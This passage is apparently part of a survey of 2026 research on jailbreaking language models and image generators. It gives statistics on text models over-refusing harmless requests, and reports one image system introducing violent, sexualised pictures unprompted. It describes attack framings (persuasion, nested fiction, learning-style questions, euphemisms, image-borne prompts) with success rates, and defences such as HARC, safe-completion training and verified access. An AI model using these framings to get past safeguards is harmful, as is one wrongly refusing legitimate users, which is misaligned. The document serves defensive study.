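It is unknown how far this applies to the strongest current models. Researchers can make such measurements only on models whose weights they can access. A wrapper that defeats Llama 3.1 8B nine times in ten may have no effect on a frontier model, as Franco's results for fixed templates on Claude suggest. The contrasts are also averages over groups of requests, so they can't show how much a model registered about any single request or predict whether it will refuse.

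### Training models to connect harm with refusal

If a jailbroken model's hidden states still encode that a request is harmful, a defence can use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard that uses these hidden states to classify requests. On persuasion prompts given to Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter. The alternative is to train the model so that the signal leads to refusal.

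Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC*, shortly before the relay study. Their measurements in Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap. Prompts based on the DAN persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both. PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewording a request until another answers it, suppressed harmfulness and activated refusal. The PAIR result is hard for any simple theory to explain, because the prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was present.

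The team also read the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again by then, but the models kept answering. This matches the earlier finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that harmful content becomes easier to detect inside the model as a reply gets longer.

HARC stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling". It fine-tunes a model with a penalty that depends on how closely the hidden states align with the two directions. For a harmful request, the penalty is

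max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse),

where p_harm and p_refuse are the cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level that both should reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and a role-play prompt gives 0.6 for harm but 0.1 for refusal. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal until it catches up. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse), which discourages both signals. HARC applies the same penalties to the opening of the answer, so that a model can still refuse if it registers the harm only after it has begun. Other parts of the training teach explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were.

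The team compared HARC with several other methods. Ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to write refusals to harmful requests, used the same training data. RepBend also changes internal representations, but more broadly. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge model:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | RepBend | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
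| Persuasion attack, success rate | 65.5% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction, success rate | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PAIR, success rate | 47.0% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Request hidden in code, success rate | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 23.9% | 87.8% | 3.5% |
| Harmless requests refused (CoCoNot) | 7.4% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 8.1% |
| Average score on five ability tests | 66.8% | 64.7% | 55.1% | 67.0% |

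The persuasion attack comes from Zeng and colleagues, and nested fiction places stories inside stories. HARC nearly eliminated both, but ordinary refusal training also stopped most of these attacks. HARC's larger advantage was in reducing over-refusal. It cut the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused by two thirds, while ordinary training more than doubled it. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals on XSTest likewise fell from 9.1% to 2.6% with HARC but rose to 33.9% with ordinary training. In Llama 3.1 70B, HARC brought the success rates of persuasion, nested fiction and PAIR below 1%.

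Requests hidden in code remained the hardest to stop, because this kind of training strengthens an existing harm signal and these prompts produced almost none. HARC is therefore better suited to framing attacks that leave the request readable than to attacks that disguise it.

Chua and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know how it works, and they found that someone with access to the model's weights can undo it by further training. The defence can therefore better protect a model that a company runs on its own servers than one that anybody can download.

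The tests of over-refusal also leave out the legitimate users whom framing attacks imitate. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program. But a security instructor or a crime novelist may need to send a request that is harmful when taken alone, and that the model recognizes as harmful. Tying refusal more closely to that recognition could make the model refuse these users as well as the impostors. Neither HARC nor the relay study measured how often that would happen.

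## Plausible purposes: when honest and dishonest requests read the same

Even a model that reliably recognizes harm needs a way to handle requests that both honest people and criminals send. Someone who asks how fraudsters win an old person's trust may be a worried daughter, a social worker or a fraudster. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful request look ordinary. In two studies from 2026, such attacks worked on most of the models tested.

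### Attacks that resemble ordinary requests

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) first tested eight known jailbreaks against a simple filter. A second copy of the model under attack scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and the researchers blocked anything below 2. They then built two versions of an automated attack, DGA-OS and DGA-CS, whose requests were meant to look normal, and sent each request to the target model once. The table shows averages over 11 models and 100 harmful requests.

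| Attack | Success without filter | Passed the filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request inside computer code | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| Nested fiction | 52% | 3% | 2% |
| Request in cipher | 49% | 16% | 10% |
| Reversed text | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| "Developer mode" | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Question about the past | 57% | 75% | 43% |
| Novel writing | 54% | 50% | 35% |
| Company training material | 16% | 53% | 9% |
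| DGA-OS | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| DGA-CS | 91% | 87% | 82% |

The filter caught nearly every request that looked strange, including attacks that worked well on the unprotected model. It let through at least half of the requests that could have come from a historian, a novelist or a company trainer, and nearly all of the new ones. On two other sets of requests, DGA-OS also succeeded 94% and 97% of the time, compared with 59% and 68% for the best older attack. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, let through at least 86% of the requests from either version.

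These success rates probably overstate the danger. The judge model, GPT-4, was given only the answer and counted the attack as successful if the answer contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so a public warning that explains how a scam works might count. But a separate harmfulness score averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many answers went further than a warning would. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the attack only as a whole, so they can't say whether it works because it resembles normal requests.

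The requests were also not truly indistinguishable from honest ones. When the researchers had GPT-4o describe the pattern in some examples and gave that description to a filter running on o4-mini, the filter let through only 4% to 15% of the DGA-OS requests. The attack therefore has a recognizable form, but the team did not measure how many honest requests share it, so the filter may block many of those too.

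### Learning-style requests

In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that read like a curious student's questions. They rewrote 50 harmful requests in this style, sent each once to 22 models, and compared the results with four existing attacks. The strongest of those was Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack.

| Model | Learning-style | Persuasion | Plain request |
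|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Ernie 4.0 Turbo | 38% | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 74% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 84% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 62% | 0% |
| Average of all 22 models | 75% | 69% | 12% |

On average, a request worked on 16.5 of the 22 models. The advantage over persuasion was modest on average but large on Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted the novelist's pretext in all 15 of Mustafa and colleagues' tasks. The two tests used different requests and scoring, but the contrast suggests a model can resist one pretext and have almost no defence against another. The other three attacks averaged 46%, 29% and 16%.

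The rates changed little when the researchers varied the stated reason for asking, and some requests worked without one, so a defence that checks whether the user's reason is believable would have had little to check.

The scoring was crude because any reply counted as a success unless it contained one of 37 listed phrases, most of them apologies or other signs of refusal near the start. A check with GPT-5 as the judge gave similar results on five of the models, with success rates between 80% and 96%.

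Luo, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models recognized harmless requests. They changed the original 50 requests to make them harmless, for instance by asking about a cake in the shape of a bomb. On average, nine models answered 91% of the learning-style attacks but only 75% of these harmless requests. Adding an instruction to put safety before helpfulness reduced the figures to 41% and 58%, so it stopped many attacks but also blocked more honest users. Automatically rewording the requests raised the answer rate to 87% for harmless ones and left it at 89% for attacks. The models seem to have refused many harmless requests because of their wording, although the phrase list may have exaggerated the problem by counting some answers as refusals merely because they mentioned illegality.

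### What a rule that reads only the text can do

If an honest user and a malicious one send exactly the same words, a rule based only on those words can't serve one and refuse the other, except by chance. Better training or a larger model won't change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two users.

The rule can still be right on average. Let m be the share of malicious users among those who send a given text, B the benefit of a full answer to an honest user, and H the harm that follows when a malicious user gets one. The expected value of answering is

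(1 − m)B − mH,

and it is positive when m is below B / (B + H). In an invented example, 10,000 people send the same request, a full answer is worth 1 unit to each honest user, and each malicious user does 100 units of harm with it. Refusing everyone has a value of zero.

| Malicious share | Benefit | Harm | Net value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 1,000 | +8,990 |
| 0.5% | 9,950 | 5,000 | +4,950 |
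| 1% | 9,900 | 10,000 | −100 |
| 5% | 9,500 | 50,000 | −40,500 |

The break-even share of malicious users is 1/101, just under 1%. If the harm were 10 units, the share would be about 9%. A company can therefore reasonably answer questions about common scams and refuse questions about pathogens, even if the same share of users is malicious in both cases.

Nobody knows these numbers well. The harm should include only what the answer adds beyond what the user could find elsewhere, which is hard to estimate. The share of malicious requests also changes, because attackers start using a wording once they learn it works, and a rule that was right for that wording may then become wrong.

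The benefits in the table are also a matter of opinion. Xu and colleagues told 95 people that both answering and refusing carried risks, then asked them whether a model should answer seven requests that came with an everyday justification.

| Subject of the request | Should answer | Not sure | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How personal data gets stolen | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Scams aimed at parents | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
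| Psychological manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| A burglary in the news | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| A hacked website | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| A bomb made at a school | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Pornographic sites to block | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

About half of respondents wanted the model to answer the questions on scams, data theft and manipulation, where the information could help a victim. Two thirds also said that a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. The survey was small and asked only whether the model should answer, not what the answer should contain.

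The argument applies only to rules based solely on the text. A deployed system can also use other information, such as earlier conversations, the account's record, and how an agent uses its tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tests it on discussions of self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra can also apply a stricter limit to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people who send identical text may get different answers.

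Such information can be missing or misleading. A new account has no history, a stolen account has its owner's history rather than the thief's, and an honest researcher who works on dangerous subjects may have a history that looks alarming. Collecting this information also means monitoring users who have done nothing suspicious.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's main response is to make the decision depend less on who is asking. Its summary page, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a display, a pupil with a school project or someone building explosives. The accompanying technical paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), shows that an older model, o3, answered a neutral version of such a question in full but refused a blunter version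 that asked for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, depending on the apparent intent.

Safe-completion training instead focuses on what the answer would enable someone to do. In the first of its two stages, an existing reasoning model receives a request and the written policy for that type of content, reasons about the policy, and writes an answer. A judge model then removes the examples with unsafe answers. The new model trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer without the policy text, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory. These examples teach it to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general information where the policy restricts the details, and to decline the rest with a reason and safer alternatives.

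The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets a score s for safety and a score h for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or, where that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering something useful instead. The safety score falls gradually with the severity of a violation. With invented scores for a single borderline request, the rewards might look like this:

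| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| General explanation with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a seriously unsafe answer. If training added them instead, the full instructions would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Multiplying also makes a bare refusal score worse than an answer that is both safe and useful.

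OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate it by materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters if the user states it. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should be refused an answer even to a general question, but an attacker with a plausible pretext will not announce such a plan.

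In the example with 10,000 users, suppose a general answer is worth 0.6 units to each honest user and lets each malicious user do only 5 units of harm. If 1% of users are malicious, the general answer has a net value of 5,940 − 500 = +5,440, compared with −100 for the full answer and zero for a refusal. It remains better than refusing until almost 11% of users are malicious. If only 0.1% are malicious, however, the full answer is worth more, so honest users lose something by getting only the general one.

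### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and in two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model judge the answers. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but it is also newer and more capable, so these gains can't be attributed to the training method alone.

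The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these requests, but the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point in the controlled pair, was on malicious requests. Much of this gain comes from the scale, which gave a bare refusal the lowest score and a reply that added some safety advice one point more. Human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 requests, many about crime. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-training answers safe. They found the safe-completion answer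 more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Results from outside OpenAI are less favourable. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DGA-OS succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5 and 92% on o3, while DGA-CS succeeded 76% and 72% of the time. GPT-5 was no more resistant than o3, its predecessor, to the kind of request that safe completion should handle well. This may be partly because the judge counted as successes answers that gave general information OpenAI's policy allows. But GPT-5's answers to DGA-OS on the main set of requests averaged 4.9 out of 5 for harmfulness, which is hard to explain if they were harmless overviews.

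### Use in later models

Safe completion has since become a standard measure at OpenAI. The Astra system card uses the share of safe completions as its main metric for difficult conversations, and it tests the model without the surrounding filters. On biology, it reports:

| Request type and measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
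| Ambiguous, answered safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused about twice as many harmless requests, 2.2% compared with 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the same trade-off in the version with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both counts across all subjects, so the company may have accepted more over-refusal in biology because the possible harm is so large.

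Other developers and researchers have taken a similar approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within policy and more helpful, though without an explicit combined score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to safe and informative answers. Its own method adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. The method doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but tries to make the refusals more constructive.

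### Adding up partial answers

A policy applied to each answer separately can let a user piece together information that it would block in a single answer. The user might ask for a general overview, then ask a narrower question about each part, perhaps in separate conversations. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this case, with harmless-looking steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products.

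How serious this is depends on what the partial answers leave out. A hundred partial answers that all withhold the same crucial details are hardly more dangerous than one, but if they leave out different details, the user can fill the gaps in one from another. In the invented example, a partial answer carried 5 units of harm and a full one 100, so twenty partial answers would match a full one if their harms added up.

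OpenAI relies partly on the assumption that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems specific to their own work. In that case, refusals, blocks and bans can slow them down even if a single harmful answer gets through. For cyberattacks, OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole operation or campaign. It also monitors for accounts that keep returning to risky tasks, and may restrict or ban them.

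Such monitoring is weaker against a user with several accounts, and one company can't see what the same person asks another company's model. Astra's multi-turn jailbreak tests don't settle the question either, because they count a failure when the model gives unsafe assistance, but here each answer may be acceptable. Safe completion therefore reduces what an attacker can get from one request, but companies still need a way to recognize when many requests come from the same person.

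### Checking the person instead of the text

A company can also ask users to prove who they are and give verified professionals wider access. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model with fewer restrictions, for work such as finding flaws in software, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for more aggressive work, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

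Applicants must verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work, accept monitoring and stay within approved uses. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

Verification makes a large difference to what the models will do. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a software flaw with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, which companies commission to test their own defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate set of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure what an approved user can get, not how well the checks keep attackers out.

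OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for selected institutions that already had a service agreement with the company and could pass biosafety and security checks. OpenAI still monitors approved biologists and blocks them from getting the most dangerous kinds of help.

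In the earlier example, verification would split the 10,000 users into two groups. Suppose that 2,000 pass the checks and only one of them is malicious, while the other 8,000 include the remaining 99 malicious users. Full answers for the verified group are worth 1,999 − 100 = +1,899, and general answers for the rest are worth about +4,246. The total is 6,145, compared with 5,440 from giving everybody the general answer. But if wider access let the one malicious verified user do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the total would fall to 5,245, which is less than 5,440.

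OpenAI recognizes this risk in its threat model, which includes trusted users' stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. It also acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from their own unauthorized actions. Identity checks can't establish what someone will do next, so the programmes combine them with monitoring.

Honest users face obstacles before they get access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI says that its standard safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and cause "high friction" for some life scientists. It calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" and offers its access programmes as a remedy. But before Astra's release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers could use it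 for advanced security work at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. An independent researcher, a student or a small laboratory may find it harder than a large company to produce the right papers, even if their purpose is just as good.

Most people with an ambiguous request could not use such a programme. No professional register covers people who fear that a parent has fallen for a scam or that a partner is manipulating them, and few would hand over identity documents to ask about it. Novelists, who already have requests for harmless fiction refused, have no obvious credential either. For these users, the quality of the general answer matters much more than access to the full one.

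## Image generators: violent and sexual pictures from innocent-looking requests

A model that answers an ambiguous question in text can leave out the dangerous details. An image generator has less room to do this, and it can break its developer's rules in response to a request that seems innocent. In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, showed the BBC an example. According to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, Mindgard had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for making funny pictures. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.4, responded with pictures of badly injured, dead and captive people, some of them sexualised, as well as nudity and sexual posing. The prompt named none of these subjects. The people in the pictures were invented adults.

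Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC got in touch, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard responded that further small changes still produced such pictures. Mindgard had also earlier found a way to make nude pictures of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but Mindgard showed the BBC that an alternative method still worked.

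Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, suggests that OpenAI had only added a simple classifier to catch the prompt. This is a guess, but it resembles a 2023 finding by Shen and colleagues that small changes in wording got old jailbreaks past ChatGPT's new defences. Mindgard reports that the prompt also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, with more stylised results. Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

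Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from the publicity. It doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often they succeeded. BBC journalists saw how the prompt worked and looked at some of the pictures, which confirms that the failure was real but not how often it happened. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt "perfectly innocent-looking", though the company's account suggests the wording was less neutral. The prompt was also not a framing attack in the strict sense, because it contained no forbidden request to disguise. The system introduced the forbidden subject itself, so checking the user's words would reveal little.

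### The stages of protection

Image products usually combine a language model that handles the conversation with an image model that makes the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes several layers of protection around them.

Classifiers first check whether a request breaks the rules and block it if it does. Artistic, historical and educational framings work mainly at this step, because the classifiers have to predict from words what a picture will show, and most requests that mention classical painting or medicine lead to acceptable pictures. Euphemisms get past the classifiers by leaving out the words that usually signal a forbidden picture.

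A language model may then rewrite the request, a step that Mustafa and colleagues included in their guess at a typical pipeline. OpenAI's Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model develops a basic prompt into a more carefully planned picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. But a rewriting model can also add details the user never mentioned, and if it accepts a false artistic purpose, it may add details to suit. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to monitor all the text and pictures that go into the image generator.

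Developers can also remove explicit pictures from the training data, which makes the image model worse at producing them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, says the company uses classifiers to reduce such material. Filtering can't remove everything, because a model must be able to draw bodies, blood and weapons for many legitimate pictures. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* assumes that image models can produce harmful content despite data filtering and classifiers. At this step, a pretext probably matters less than the appearance of what it describes. A nude statue looks much like a nude person, so a model that can draw one can nearly draw the other.

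Finally, OpenAI's monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This should be the hardest check to mislead with a pretext, because a false purpose doesn't change what the picture shows. But context still matters, because OpenAI's guidelines forbid erotica and extreme gore except where a scientific, historical, news or artistic setting makes them appropriate. The monitor for Images 2.5 also considers the intent behind the prompt, which can help it recognize malicious requests but could also make it easier to mislead with a false purpose.

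In the Mindgard case, the pictures passed every stage. The violent subject must have come from the language model or the image model, but neither company has said which. ChatGPT titled one picture "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the system could describe the subject in words.

### Five framings on four products

The image part of *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, the 2025 paper by Mustafa and colleagues, describes five framings and shows example pictures but reports no success rates. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, published nine months later, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same framings on four products with their default safeguards on. They made 150 attempts with each framing, using varied prompts. The table shows the success rates.

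| Framing | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art or cultural history | 62.0% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 59.7% |
| Fashion or lifestyle | 50.7% | 49.3% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| Education or medicine | 50.0% | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| Euphemism (a body described as an object) | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Threat with an innocent explanation | 59.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 58.7% |

The products differed by at most ten percentage points for any one framing. In the team's earlier test of text models, the novelist's pretext had worked on none to all of the tasks, depending on the model. Anthropic's models, the most resistant in several text studies, were not in this comparison of image generators.

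The last framing in the table is the clearest example of a prompt that can pass a check but still produce a threatening picture. The prompt gives a harmless explanation for a threatening detail, so a check of the prompt may accept it. The picture shows only the threat, because the explanation cannot appear in it. Mustafa and colleagues think this framing can also get past the final check, since such a picture may imply violence without showing any.

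These rates are less reliable than they appear. The table has no matching rates for direct requests, so it can't show how much each framing added. The researchers judged success using automated safety checkers and their own inspection. Some of the pictures they aimed for, such as nude sculpture, might be acceptable art under a product's own rules. Four of the 20 rates are also impossible if each of the 150 attempts either succeeded or failed. Grok's 63.0%, for instance, would require 94.5 successes.

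The team also compared its framings with automated attacks on an old version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. The euphemism succeeded for about 52% of requests when the model made one picture per request and about 72% when it made four. The best automated attack reached 66% and 87%. At least on this old model, a user without technical skill could succeed about four-fifths as often as the best automated attack.

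### What image models produce without filters

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested five open models with their external filters switched off to see how much protection the image models alone provide. They had a language model turn ordinary news captions into openly harmful picture descriptions, without any pretext. Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, 250 for each of the five kinds of harmful prompt and 250 for the original captions. Each picture received at least four ratings.

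| Prompt aimed at | Pictures with that kind of harm | Pictures with moderate or extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | not shown separately |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | not shown separately |

Training gave much less protection against gore than against sexual content, probably in part because developers have concentrated on removing pornography. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has built-in safety measures, produced violent pictures for 98% of the gore prompts but sexual ones for only 36% of the sexual prompts. Users had retrained two of the five models and promoted them as able to make explicit content. These two produced sexual pictures for 54% and 50% of the sexual prompts, less often than FLUX.1-dev, a standard model, which did so for 66%.

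Only 0.4% of the pictures made from the original captions were violent, and 0.8% were sexual. Earlier research cited by Giakoumoglou and colleagues describes "harm amplification", in which a model adds harmful content that an apparently safe prompt didn't contain. This was rare in the test, so ordinary requests don't often lead to gore by accident. Mindgard's prompt probably worked because of something particular in its wording.

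The researchers also ran the pictures through three moderation tools: Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's public moderation tool and Amazon Rekognition. The tools were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed a substantial share of the harmful ones. They were especially poor at recognizing stereotypes and hate speech. An operator that adds one of these tools to an open model could therefore still show users many harmful pictures.

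### How much OpenAI's checks catch

OpenAI tested its checks on Images 2.0 with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. Another model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus judgment. It then measured which of the forbidden pictures each check would have stopped.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
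| Share of these that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the picture check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

In thinking mode, more than half of the forbidden pictures came from requests that the prompt check would have allowed. The reasoning model had already made most of the harmful requests safe, and the rest were presumably harder to recognize. Both checks therefore missed a larger share in this mode, but there were fewer forbidden pictures to begin with, so the forbidden pictures that would have reached the user made up just under 0.9% of all pictures in either mode.

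The two checks also tended to fail on different pictures. In standard mode, the picture check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If these errors were independent, both checks would miss about 2.9% of the pictures (0.127 × 0.228), and they actually both missed 3.9%. In thinking mode, they would both miss about 12% if the errors were independent, and they actually both missed 12.5%. A second check is valuable when errors are this close to independent, but an attacker can look for prompts that get past both. Mindgard apparently found one, if the version of ChatGPT it tested used Images 2.0. The BBC didn't report whether it did.

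The average also doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts. At a success rate of 0.87%, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one forbidden picture. A prompt that works well could succeed in far fewer attempts, and people can share it.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI used a different set of prompts. The better of the two new models showed users an unsafe picture in 1.09% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference is not statistically significant.

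| Outcome for the better Images 2.5 model | Sexual prompts | Violent or gory prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user received a safe picture | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| The safeguards blocked the request or picture | 89.1% | 16.3% |
| The user received an unsafe picture | 0.52% | 0.64% |

The safeguards blocked nearly all the sexual prompts, whereas most violent ones led to a picture that OpenAI's rules allow. The model may have softened the violence, or the rules may permit much of it. For sexual content, Images 2.0 had shown an unsafe picture in 2.07% of cases. That rate matches four failures in 193 prompts and the later rate matches one, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

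Both tests used only prompts meant to cause harm, so their failure rates don't directly measure how often forbidden pictures get through in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. If one in a million were a forbidden picture that got through, that would be 4,000 a week. Neither system card gives the share of harmless requests that the checks block, which artists, historians and medical illustrators would need to know.

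### Writing inside pictures, and video

Some attacks put the harmful content in writing inside the picture, where a check may miss it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested whether seven current image models would produce such pictures. On one set of requests, asking directly succeeded between 24% and 34% of the time. Existing jailbreak templates did little better, at 24% to 38%, but the paper's own attack reached 44% on GPT Image 1.5, 70% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 82% on Hunyuan 3.0. To catch these pictures, the final check has to read the writing and judge its meaning, as a text filter would.

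Video generators often accept a picture along with the written request, which gives attackers another way around the safeguards. *The Price of Consistency* (2026) moved the harmful part of the request from the text to the picture. Against three commercial products with built-in safeguards, the attack's average success rate was 62.1% for Sora 2, 75.4% for Hailuo 2.3 and 77.5% for Grok Imagine. The averages for five open models were similar, ranging from 66.3% to 73.7%, so the commercial products' safeguards made little difference to this attack.

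*SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which also gives video models a picture and a text, found that two commercial models were clearly safer than three open ones across ten kinds of harm. The two results are compatible, because filters can stop many harmful requests and still fail against an attack designed to get around them. To address a similar problem in picture editing, Images 2.5 checks the uploaded picture and the written instruction together, since either can be harmless alone, as with a holiday photo and a request to change someone's clothes.

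### How pictures differ from text

A picture of sexual violence or a fake nude of a colleague can cause harm as soon as someone sees it, while instructions for a weapon do no harm until someone uses them. The usual compromise for text, a general answer without working details, therefore doesn't work as well for images. A generator can draw a milder picture, as thinking mode often does, but it can't make an explicit one safe by leaving out a technical step.

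Pictures can also contain dangerous instructions. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce pictures, such as infographics, that would help a beginner make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI now applies a special biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs of its image models.

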